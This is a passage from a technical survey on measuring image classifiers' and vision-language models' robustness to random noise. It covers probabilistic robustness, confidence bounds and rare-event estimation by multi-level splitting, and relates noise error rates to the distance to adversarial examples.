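Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted a test of human eyesight to vision-language models, which some researchers call multimodal language models. They showed eight models noise limited to one frequency band, at 160 levels of contrast, and asked whether the image contained a pattern. A model's detection threshold is the contrast at which it answered yes half the time, and its sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold.

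They then added band-limited Gaussian noise to photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. The noise had the same RMS size in every band, so differences in accuracy between bands had to come from frequency. For the two models they report, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, accuracy fell most at the frequencies each model detected best.

This link would let a tester use a simple yes-or-no task, without labelled photographs, to predict which noise frequencies a model handles poorly. But two models from one family are little evidence for a general rule, and the measured sensitivity also depended on how the question was worded. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues call the added noise "adversarial", but they drew it at random and did not search for noise that causes errors. Their results therefore measure accuracy under random noise within one band, not accuracy under adversarial attack.

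Wani and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-2B with low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum Gaussian noise. All three changed about half of the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers conclude that the model depends on the whole spectrum, not mainly on low frequencies.

That rate is surprisingly high. Even their strongest noise has an RMS size of about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and rotating the image changed only 12% of the same model's answers. In *Mind the Spike*, a larger model from the same family lost only 12 points of accuracy at σ = 0.45. The difference might come from the choice of questions or from the scale on which the program adds the noise. Running the same program with the noise set to zero would show whether some answers change for another reason. The formula Wani and colleagues give also doesn't restore the noise to its original size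 after filtering, so the three kinds may not have been equally strong. Their band-limited attacks are better evidence that both low and high frequencies matter.

Deliberate changes to an image's frequencies can also affect other tasks. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that changes too subtle for people to see altered five models' captions and their judgements of whether an image was real or generated.

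Classifiers usually resize an image before processing it, which can remove high-frequency waves. Shrinking an image to half its width, for example, removes waves that repeat every two or three pixels, so a model may appear robust to frequencies that never reach it. A tester can check for this by resizing a wave on a plain grey background in the same way and measuring how much of its amplitude remains.

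### Error maps in recent work on image classifiers

*The Shape of Events* (2026) compares image classifiers by measuring their ImageNet accuracy under noise in one frequency band at a time. The frequencies range from 0 to π, the frequency of a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel. A model trained to rely on edges outperformed its comparison model mainly at high frequencies, and the two were much closer in the lower half of the range. A white-noise test would have combined these results into one number.

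Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, used wave error maps to study pruning, which removes weights from a network to make it smaller and faster. They used four methods to remove 90% of the weights from CIFAR-10 networks. They then measured how much the error rate rose at each frequency, as a percentage of the unpruned network's error rate.

| Pruning method | Mean rise (%) | Rise at low frequencies (%) | Rise at high frequencies (%) |
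|---|---|---|---|
| Ueno and colleagues' method | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| HAP | 5.0 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| OBD | 5.0 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| AdaSAP | 14.7 | 12.5 | 15.3 |

For OBD and HAP, the damage is more than twice as large at low frequencies as at high ones. The mean doesn't show this difference because low frequencies make up only about a fifth of the map.

The rises at high frequencies may be small because the waves had already reduced the unpruned network to guessing, not because pruning did little harm there. Guessing gives an error rate of 90%, which pruning can hardly increase. Ueno and colleagues do not give the norm of their waves, so it is unclear how many frequencies had reached this limit. Repeating the map at a lower norm, where the unpruned network still classifies most images correctly, would show whether the high-frequency result holds.

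## How many noisy copies to test

A tester with a limited number of classifier runs has to choose how many inputs to test and how many noisy copies to make of each. With 10,000 runs, the tester could test one noisy copy of each of 10,000 images, 100 copies of each of 100 images, or 10,000 copies of one image.

Testing one noisy copy of each of 10,000 images gives the best estimate of noise accuracy on new images, but almost no information about any particular image. Testing 10,000 noisy copies of one image gives a precise failure rate for that image and no information about others. Testing 100 noisy copies of each of 100 images gives a rough failure rate for each image, which shows whether the failures are spread across the images or concentrated in a few.

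### Two classifiers with the same error rate

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 noisy copies of each of 100 inputs and runs two classifiers on them. Each classifier makes 1,000 errors on the 100,000 copies, a pooled error rate of 1%. Classifier A misclassifies all 1,000 copies of one input and no others. Classifier B misclassifies 10 copies of every input.

These classifiers need different remedies. If a camera can take three photographs of the same object, each with fresh noise, a majority vote cuts B's error rate from 1% to about 0.03%. The vote doesn't lower A's error rate, because A misclassifies the same objects every time.

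With one noisy copy per input, either classifier would make about one error. A second copy of each input is enough to tell them apart, because A always misclassifies both copies of some input, while B has only about a 1% chance of doing so.

### Probabilistic robustness and tolerance

Probabilistic robustness, or PR(x), is the noise accuracy at a single input x. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) introduced the failure probability, 1 − PR(x), and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses the same definition. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) extends it from one input to a whole network by averaging over inputs. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) treats the value at one input separately from the average, because A and B have the same average.

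Another summary is the share of inputs whose failure probability is at most a tolerance t:

share meeting the tolerance = share of inputs with PR(x) ≥ 1 − t

With t = 0.5%, A meets the tolerance on 99% of the inputs and B on none. With t = 2%, A meets it on 99% and B on 100%, so B is slightly ahead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents such a tolerance as a compromise between average and worst-case performance, because it lets a small proportion of perturbations cause errors.

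In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues report both summaries for a network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They used uniform noise of up to 8/255 per component and counted only images that the network classified correctly without noise. Average probabilistic robustness was 97.64%, but only 89.82% of the images met a tolerance of 1%. Since the overall failure rate was 2.36%, the network must have misclassified an average of 14–23% of the noisy copies of the other 10.18% of images. This network is therefore closer to A than to B.

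### What it means to find no failures

If the true failure rate at an input is p, the chance that n independent noisy copies produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest failure rate that remains possible is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Copies tested, none of which failed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
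|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

If a classifier has no failures on a million noisy copies, its true failure rate could still be as high as three per million, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 copies with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two.

*PRBench* used 100 copies per image, too few to confirm a 1% tolerance for any single image. An image passes if at most one copy fails, so an image with a true failure rate of 2% passes 40% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.5% fails 9% of the time. The published share of images that passed is still a useful estimate for comparing networks, but a list of those images would contain many mistakes.

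The 95% confidence also applies to each input separately. Someone who wants to be 95% sure that all 1,000 images on a list meet the tolerance can divide the allowed 5% chance of error by 1,000. Each image then needs 986 copies without a failure instead of 299.

The tester must choose n before looking at the results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) warns that an interval for a fixed number of samples is invalid if the tester stops when the estimate seems settled. Restarting the test after a failure is worse. An input with a 1% failure rate passes a single 299-copy test 5% of the time, but it passes at least one of five such tests about 22% of the time.

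### Whether samples can verify a tolerance

*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) argues that no finite number of samples can verify that an input meets a tolerance. A tester can only show that it probably does. The definition then needs a confidence level as well as an arbitrary tolerance, and results that use different values for these are hard to compare.

Certainty is indeed out of reach, but the same is true of any accuracy measured on a sample. The best reply is the exact binomial test that Mu and Lim themselves use. If k of n copies fail, the test computes the chance of seeing k or fewer failures when the true failure rate is exactly t:

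Σ C(n, i) tⁱ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies from n. If the sum is at most 0.05, the tester concludes that the input meets the tolerance. An input that does not meet it passes at most 5% of the time, for every n and without approximation. For k = 0, the sum is (1 − t)ⁿ, which leads to the zero-failure bound above.

Mu and Lim prefer a measure they call tower robustness, the probability that the classifier correctly classifies a random point near a random input. This is the same as noise accuracy under uniform noise. It doesn't require a tolerance, but it is 99% for both A and B.

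Their method of bounding the average is also less precise than measuring it directly. They test each input against a tolerance and combine the results into a lower bound for the average. With their default settings of 10% for the tolerance and 10% for the test's error rate, the bound cannot exceed 74%, even for a perfect classifier. Testing one noisy copy of each of their 10,000 test images would estimate the same average with a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

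### Why extra copies are not extra test cases

Copies of one input share whatever makes that input easy or hard. Suppose that a tester draws N inputs at random and makes m copies of each. The variance of the pooled error rate is

B/N + W/(Nm)

B is the variance of the failure rate from one input to another. W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance from the noise at a single input. More copies reduce only the second term.

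If 1% of inputs always fail and the rest never do, B is 0.0099 and W is zero. With 100 inputs, the standard error is then one percentage point, no matter how many copies the tester makes. The usual formula, applied to 100,000 copies as if they were independent, gives 0.03 points, about 30 times too small.

A tester can avoid this mistake by calculating a failure rate for each input. The standard deviation of these N rates, divided by √N, is a standard error that accounts for the differences between inputs.

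For a fixed number of runs, testing one noisy copy of each input gives the most precise noise accuracy, if there are enough labelled inputs. If the claim concerns only the N inputs in the test, the first term disappears and extra copies improve precision as much as new inputs would. This might apply to a fixed set of road signs that a camera has to recognise.

### Comparing two models on the same noise

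Testing two models on the same noisy inputs makes the comparison fair and also more precise. Suppose that on 1,000 noisy images both models fail on 80, only the first fails on another 30, and only the second fails on another 10. Their error rates are 11% and 9%.

If each model had been tested on its own images with its own noise, the standard error of the two-point difference would be 1.3 points, and the difference could easily be chance. With shared images and noise, the 80 joint failures cancel out, leaving only the 40 disagreements, and the standard error falls to 0.6 points. If the models were equally good, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would be about 0.2%.

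Part of this gain comes from using the same images, and the shared noise adds to it. Each image should still have its own noise draw. If a tester adds the same draw to every image, the result may depend on a peculiarity of that draw, which averaging over many images does not remove.

### Estimating rare failures by multi-level splitting

Plain sampling needs many noisy copies when failures are rare. With n copies, the relative standard error of an estimated small failure rate p is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent rule that a failure rate of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. A failure rate of one in a million therefore takes 100 million noisy copies of a single input.

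Webb and colleagues reduce the number of noisy copies needed with multi-level splitting, a method that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for simulating particles. The classifier scores each label and chooses the one with the highest score. The method uses the margin s, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct label. It is negative when the classifier is right and at least zero when it is wrong (a tie counts as an error).

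Few noisy copies reach s = 0, but many come part of the way. The method places thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … below zero and writes the failure probability as a product:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_last)

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate sample. With the settings that Webb and colleagues used in their first experiment, the procedure is as follows:

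1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the input and compute the margin of each.
2. Set L₁ at the value that the highest 10% of the margins reach. The first factor is 0.1.
3. Discard the copies below L₁ and duplicate the others at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Propose a small random change to the noise in each copy, and repeat this 1,000 times. Reject any change that takes the margin below L₁. Accept or reject the others by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which keeps the copies distributed like the original noise above the threshold.
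5. Set the next threshold at the value that the highest 10% of the new margins reach, and repeat steps 3 and 4 with it. When at least 10% of the margins are zero or higher, set the final threshold to zero and record the share that reaches it.
6. Multiply all the factors.

For uniform noise, the rule in step 4 accepts every change that stays within the permitted range. For Gaussian noise, it always accepts a change that shortens the perturbation, and it accepts a change from δ to a longer δ′ with probability exp(−(‖δ′‖₂² − ‖δ‖₂²)/(2σ²)) if the proposed changes are symmetric. Without this rule, the copies would drift to perturbations larger than the noise normally produces.

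If six factors are 0.1 and the last is 0.4, the estimated failure probability is 4 × 10⁻⁷. The six rounds of moves take 60 million classifier runs, compared with 250 million for plain sampling at 10% error. The saving grows quickly as failures become rarer. At a failure probability of 10⁻¹², splitting takes about 110 million runs, while plain sampling takes 10¹⁴.

Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already used formal verification to check 500 input regions for violations. They found violations in 172 and proved that the other 328 had none. Splitting found a violation in all 172, whereas plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed the 8 where violations were rarest. Neither method reported a violation in the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling.

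The method also worked on image classifiers. For a network with about two million parameters, its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling where failures were common enough to compare the two.

### When splitting gives a wrong estimate

The most common danger is that the copies do not move far enough in step 4. They then stay close to the few copies they descend from and do not represent all the noise above the threshold. Webb and colleagues needed more moves for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, whose images have about a quarter as many components. A tester can check for this problem by doubling the number of moves and seeing whether the estimate changes. In their experiments, keeping more than 10% of the copies at each threshold also introduced bias.

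Separate failure regions are harder to detect. Suppose the margin rises gradually towards one region, while another is small and surrounded by inputs with low margins. The early thresholds may eliminate every copy near the small region. Repeated runs may all miss it and agree closely on an estimate that is too low. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) describes how a related family of methods also struggles to cover several important regions.

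The method would not stop on its own if the noise never caused an error, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. A reported zero means only that the estimate was below this minimum. A positive estimate is stronger evidence, because the method has then produced at least one misclassified copy. Splitting also requires scores, so it does not work on a classifier that returns only labels.

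A single run does not give a confidence bound like the one for zero failures. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, methods for rare events usually give a point estimate, or an interval that is valid only for very large samples. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) addresses this by using splitting to test whether the failure probability is below a critical level, with guarantees for finite samples.

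Importance sampling is an alternative that draws more often from regions where failures are likely and gives those draws less weight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it for language models, whose failures were concentrated in parts of the range of test questions. Webb and colleagues avoided it for images because it works poorly when inputs have many components.

### How the result depends on the noise distribution

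All of these methods estimate a probability under one noise distribution, and more samples do not make the result valid for another. For example, in *PRBench*, with a limit of 0.10 on each component, the network with ordinary training had an average robustness of 61.65% under uniform noise and 44.20% under Gaussian noise.

Most of this gap probably comes from the size of the noise. If the Gaussian noise had σ equal to the limit, with larger values clipped to it, its RMS size was 0.72 times the limit, compared with 0.58 times for uniform noise. Gaussian noise with a limit of 0.08 would then be as large as uniform noise with a limit of 0.10, and the network scored almost the same in these two tests, 61.88% and 61.65%. A report that gives only the limit therefore leaves out information the reader needs.

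### Searching for a conservative distribution

Testers often do not know the distribution of the noise a classifier will meet. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the lowest probabilistic robustness over a whole set of distributions. The set has to be restricted, because if it included every distribution within the size limit, one of them could put all its probability on a single adversarial example for each input, and the measure would equal adversarial robustness.

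The search uses a Gaussian mixture, which picks one of several Gaussian distributions at random and draws from it. A small neural network sets the probability, mean and covariance of each distribution, and can base them on the image's features and label. The method draws the noise at low resolution, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and limits each noise value to a maximum. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the correct label's lead over the other labels in the classifier's output. The score comes from a separate set of test images.

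The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16/255 per component and seven Gaussians in the mixture. All figures are percentages of the images that the network classified correctly without noise. The last column is for a three-step PGD attack.

| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.21 | 95.28 | 76.29 | 3.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.94 | 92.42 | 86.84 | 5.80 |
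| VGG-16 | 93.36 | 89.08 | 74.53 | 0.49 |
| WideResNet-50 | 96.25 | 94.20 | 81.32 | 6.94 |

The learned noise changes the networks' ranking as well as their scores. ResNet-18 is the most robust of the four under uniform noise but third under learned noise, where ResNet-50 comes first.

The learned scores, however, are only upper limits on the minimum that Wang and colleagues define, as measured adversarial accuracies are. A search that can adapt the noise to each image should do at least as much damage as one that cannot, since it can also use the same noise for every image. But for ResNet-18, robustness was 84.17% when the noise depended on the image and 73.25% when it was the same for all images. Noise that depended only on the label reduced it to 64.88%, more than 11 points below the score in the table.

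The learned noise may also be unlike any real camera noise. The method enlarges it from a low resolution, so neighbouring pixels receive similar changes, whereas a sensor's electronic noise can be nearly independent from pixel to pixel. A tester who knows how the sensor's noise behaves should restrict the search to distributions that match it. Otherwise, the score will reflect disturbances that are unlikely to occur when the classifier is used.

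## How near an error can lie when noise rarely finds it

Calculating the distance to the nearest error from an error rate in noise requires an assumption about the shape of the decision boundary, even when the error rate is estimated precisely. The simplest assumption is that the boundary is flat.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Take a linear classifier with two labels whose score, s(x) = w·x + b, is positive for the correct label. Moving the input straight towards the boundary by a distance t lowers the score by t‖w‖₂, so the boundary lies at distance

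D = s(x)/‖w‖₂

Gaussian noise changes the score by w·δ, which has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The classifier makes an error when this change is below −s(x). If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the error rate is

μ = Φ(−D/σ), and therefore D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

This formula does not depend on d, the number of components, because only the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the score, and the standard deviation of that noise is σ for any d. Noise in the other d − 1 directions makes the perturbation longer without moving the input closer to the boundary.

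Ford and colleagues illustrate this with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, which puts the boundary 0.23 from the original. With three components, a typical noisy copy lies 0.17 from the original, about as far as the boundary. With 3,072 components, a typical copy lies 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the boundary.

| Error rate | Distance in units of σ | Distance at σ = 0.1 | Copies without a failure needed to show this rate or lower (95% confidence) |
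|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.48 | 3 million |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 0.60 | 3 billion |

If a classifier makes no errors on a million noisy copies, its error rate could still be three in a million, which would put a flat boundary about 0.45 away. Testing a thousand times as many copies without a failure would raise this distance only to 0.58. Stronger noise raises it more. A million copies without a failure at σ = 0.5 would put a flat boundary at least 2.26 away, but the formula then applies only if the boundary is flat over a much larger region.

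Testing at two noise levels partly checks whether the boundary is flat. If 1% of the copies fail at σ = 0.1, a flat boundary implies that 12% fail at σ = 0.2. A clearly different rate means that the boundary bends or that more than one boundary is nearby.

With K labels, there are up to K − 1 boundaries around an input, one for each wrong label. The nearest boundary accounts for at most all of the errors, so it is at least −σΦ⁻¹(μ) away. It accounts for at least 1/(K − 1) of them, so it is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ/(K − 1)) away. For a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the distance is between 0.23 and 0.31 with ten labels, and between 0.23 and 0.43 with a thousand.

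Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derive the exact error rate for a linear classifier with any number K of labels. Their formula uses a normal distribution in K − 1 dimensions, whose correlations are the cosines of the angles between the directions perpendicular to the boundaries. It counts each misclassified noisy copy once, whereas adding up the probabilities of crossing each boundary would count a copy again for every extra boundary it crosses. They also show that, under a mild condition, the formula holds for non-Gaussian noise with many independent components, such as the random-phase sine term.

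Han and colleagues approximate each decision boundary of a neural network with a flat one, computed from the network's scores and their gradients at the input. They use this to predict the error rate without running the network on noisy copies. Plain sampling needed about 10,000 copies per image for a stable estimate on small image networks. For quadratic boundaries, they prove that the approximation's possible error grows with σ and with the boundary's curvature.

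### Why random noise has to be about √d times longer

The same geometry gives the length that random noise needs to change a label. Suppose a tester moves the input along a random direction, forwards or backwards, until the label changes. If the direction makes an angle θ with the shortest path to a flat boundary, the input has to move a distance of D/|cos θ|. In d dimensions, |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d for a random direction, so the input has to move about √d times the adversarial distance D. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

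*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown a clear gap between the two kinds of robustness. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to an attacker who can search only part of the input space. They choose a random subspace with m dimensions and look for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. A random subspace contains a share of about m/d of the squared length of w, so the shortest such perturbation has length

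‖δ‖₂ ≈ √(d/m) · D

This is the ordinary adversarial distance when m = d and the random-direction distance when m = 1. For D = 0.23 and d = 3,072, an attacker who can search a quarter of the dimensions needs a perturbation of length 0.47. An attacker limited to 1% of them, or about 31 dimensions, needs a length of 2.3, still less than half the length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. A perturbation can therefore be almost entirely random and still be much more harmful than pure noise.

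For a single random direction, the factor √d gives only the order of magnitude. In half of all directions, the nearest error is more than 1.48√d times the adversarial distance away, and in one in twenty it is more than 16√d times that distance away. The variation shrinks as m grows. For m of at least 250, the theorem's upper and lower limits are within about 15% of √(d/m) · D.

### How much the boundary may curve

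A curved boundary follows the same law if it is flat enough over the length of the perturbation. A boundary with radius of curvature R departs from a flat one by about L²/(2R) over a sideways distance L. A random perturbation of length √d · D is almost entirely sideways, so the departure can reach dD²/(2R). R has to be several times d · D for this departure to be small compared with D.

Fawzi and colleagues turn this into a theorem. At each point of the boundary between two labels, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits entirely on one side. They do this on both sides, take the smaller radius, and then take the smallest value over the whole boundary. The theorem requires this radius R to satisfy

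R ≥ 5ζ · (d/m) · D

where ζ is a factor of at least 1 that approaches 1 for large m. If the condition holds for all nearby boundaries, the shortest perturbation in the subspace is between about 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) · D for large m, with high probability. The condition applies separately to each pair of labels, so it permits the sharp corners where three regions meet.

For a random direction in a 224 × 224 colour image, the radius has to be more than 750,000 times the adversarial distance. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, 500 times is roughly enough. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary in neural networks instead of measuring this radius, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. In one network, the curvature of the slices was low enough to meet the condition for m = d/1,000. This supports the assumption near ordinary images but does not prove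 it, since a slice shows only two of the possible directions.

### Experiments on the √(d/m) law

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four networks with 1,000 images each. For every image, they estimated the adversarial distance, drew a random subspace and searched it for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. The table shows the mean length divided by the predicted length, with the standard deviation across images.

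| Network and images | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages are within 10% of the prediction. The individual ImageNet results at m = d/100 vary more than the random choice of subspace can explain, since that alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.02. The extra variation probably comes from differently shaped boundaries or imperfect searches.

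In another demonstration, the subspace contained only shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". With d/m = 228, the law predicts a perturbation about 15 times the adversarial distance. The search found a combination of these words that changed a photograph's label but was invisible to people.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the law by measuring how often attacks succeeded. They ran PGD on a ResNet-50 with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and allowed it to change only a random selection of m of the d pixel values. The curves of success rate against the permitted ℓ2 norm differed widely with m, but became nearly identical when they multiplied each norm by √(m/d). For a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, the factor was m/d, because an attacker who can change only a tenth of the values by a fixed amount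 can lower a linear score by only about a tenth as much as one who can change them all. Attack success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values.

None of these experiments measures a large sample of purely random perturbations, but Franceschi and colleagues did so with VGG-19 and 30,000 ImageNet photographs. They added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels and increased it until 15% of the noisy copies changed label. At that point, the noise was mostly between ½√d and 2√d times as long as the estimated adversarial distance. For ordinary white noise and a flat boundary, the exact factor at this error rate is 0.96√d. Some photographs with many white pixels needed noise longer than this range, possibly because white pixels often belong to the background.

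They also applied the law to rounding. Reducing the number of brightness levels adds an error that behaves much like uniform random noise, so a network should tolerate coarse rounding even when an attacker needs only a tiny change to alter its label. VGG-19 gave most photographs the same label after each value was rounded to 3 bits, or 8 levels instead of 256.

### Noise of a fixed length becomes less revealing as d grows

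In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue that random sampling is an exponentially inefficient way to detect a nearby error. This is consistent with the linear formula, in which the error rate does not depend on d, because they fix the total length of the noise, whereas the formula fixes σ.

If a tester draws perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius r, the probability of crossing a flat boundary at distance D is at most

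½ (1 − D²/r²)^(d/2)

For noise ten times as long as the adversarial distance, this limit is 0.30 for d = 100 and about one in ten million for d = 3,072. As d grows, the same total length spreads over more components, and less of it points towards the boundary. To keep the error rate constant, the tester has to increase the length in proportion to √d, which means keeping σ constant.

Sutton and colleagues tested this on images for which a gradient-based attack had succeeded. They made 2,000 random perturbations of each image, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the smallest successful attack. The table shows the share of images for which at least one perturbation caused an error. For the three smaller datasets, it gives the median over two-class networks. The last column shows the share that a flat boundary at the attack's distance would give.

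| Test images and network | d | Up to 2 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times | Flat boundary, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | – | – | 2.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | – | – | 1.4% | 0% |

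Random noise failed to produce most of the errors that the attack had found, even when the noise was five times as long as the attack's perturbation. Still, on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, it caused errors far more often than the flat-boundary calculation predicts. One likely reason is that the attack did not find the nearest error. If the true distance to the nearest error on CIFAR-10 were 0.6 times the attack's distance, a flat boundary would give at least one error for about half of the images at the largest noise length.

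This explanation does not work for Fashion MNIST, where noise caused errors for fewer images than predicted. The boundary may bend away from many of these images, so that errors occupy less space than they would if it were flat. The law describes averages well, but its predictions of very rare events can be far off.

The distance between the data and the boundary also matters. Sutton and colleagues consider two classes that fill the two halves of a d-dimensional ball. With no gap between the halves, a typical point is about 1/√d from the boundary, and noise of fixed length moves it towards or away from the boundary by a similar amount, so the error rate does not vanish as d grows. With a fixed gap, the error rate under noise falls exponentially with d, although an attacker still needs only a step slightly longer than the distance to the boundary.

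### What the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality bounds

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns distances to errors and requires no assumption about the boundary. The classical isoperimetric problem is to find the shape that encloses a given area with the shortest perimeter, which is a circle. The Gaussian version is to find the region that contains a given share of the noisy copies and has as few other copies as possible close to it. The solution is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

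If the error region contains a share μ of the noisy copies, then for every distance t,

P(a noisy copy lies within t of an error) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ)

Setting the right side to one half shows that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The linear formula gives the same expression for the distance from the clean input. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47.

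The clean input can be much farther from an error than its noisy copies are. Suppose that a classifier with 3,072 inputs labels every point within 5.71 of an image correctly and every point beyond that wrongly. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time, which is therefore the error rate. A typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. A noise error rate alone therefore doesn't prove that a clean input has a nearby adversarial example.

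The inequality does apply directly if the classifier's normal inputs are already noisy, such as photographs taken in low light, because an attacker then starts from a noisy image. Moving errors far from such images requires an extremely low error rate. Ford and colleagues calculate that it must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for σ = 0.6 and a distance of 5.

They measured how close five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks came to this limit. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and recorded the median distance to an error. The distances were close to the largest the inequality allows for the observed error rates. Because PGD can miss the nearest error, the true distances may be somewhat shorter. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distances mainly by lowering the error rate in noise, since the networks had little other room to improve.

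### How close trained networks come to the linear prediction

Ford and colleagues also measured the distance from clean images to nearby errors. For each image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error should be 2.33σ away. They plotted medians over groups of 50 images for ordinary networks, networks trained with Gaussian noise and an adversarially trained network.

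Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most, with errors farther away than its performance in noise implied. Gaussian augmentation affected the tolerated σ more, while adversarial training affected the distance more. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so it could not test the prediction for images with a tolerated σ above 0.43.

At σ = 0.05, the network misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image. If the boundary is flat, that rate puts it 0.11 from the image, close to the 0.12 at which PGD found an error. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the misclassified copies. Each copy was about 2.8 from the image, but their average was 0.33 away and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels the random sideways parts of the noise and keeps the shared part that points towards the boundary. A tester can therefore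 build a fairly small adversarial perturbation from random failures, without using gradients.

The classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. If the decision boundary were flat, the nearest error with that label would be 0.246 from the original photograph. A PGD attack targeting the label found one at 0.189. The typical noisy copy was 31.4 from the original, more than 160 times as far as the error PGD found.

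An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits was an exception. It was more robust than an ordinary network to small changes in each pixel, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, in which a network treats each pixel as either black or white. With a threshold at half brightness, changes below 0.5 have no effect on a black or white pixel. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels over the threshold, which puts white specks across the image. The boundary of such a network is far from flat, so its robustness to small changes and its accuracy in noise do not predict each other.

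### Small perturbations in untrained convolutional networks

Recent theory shows that a network can have nearby errors before it has learned anything from data. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks with random weights that assign one of two labels by the sign of their output. They prove that, with probability at least 0.95, one gradient step changes the label. If most of the input values are not close to zero, the length of this step is of order

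‖x‖₂/√d

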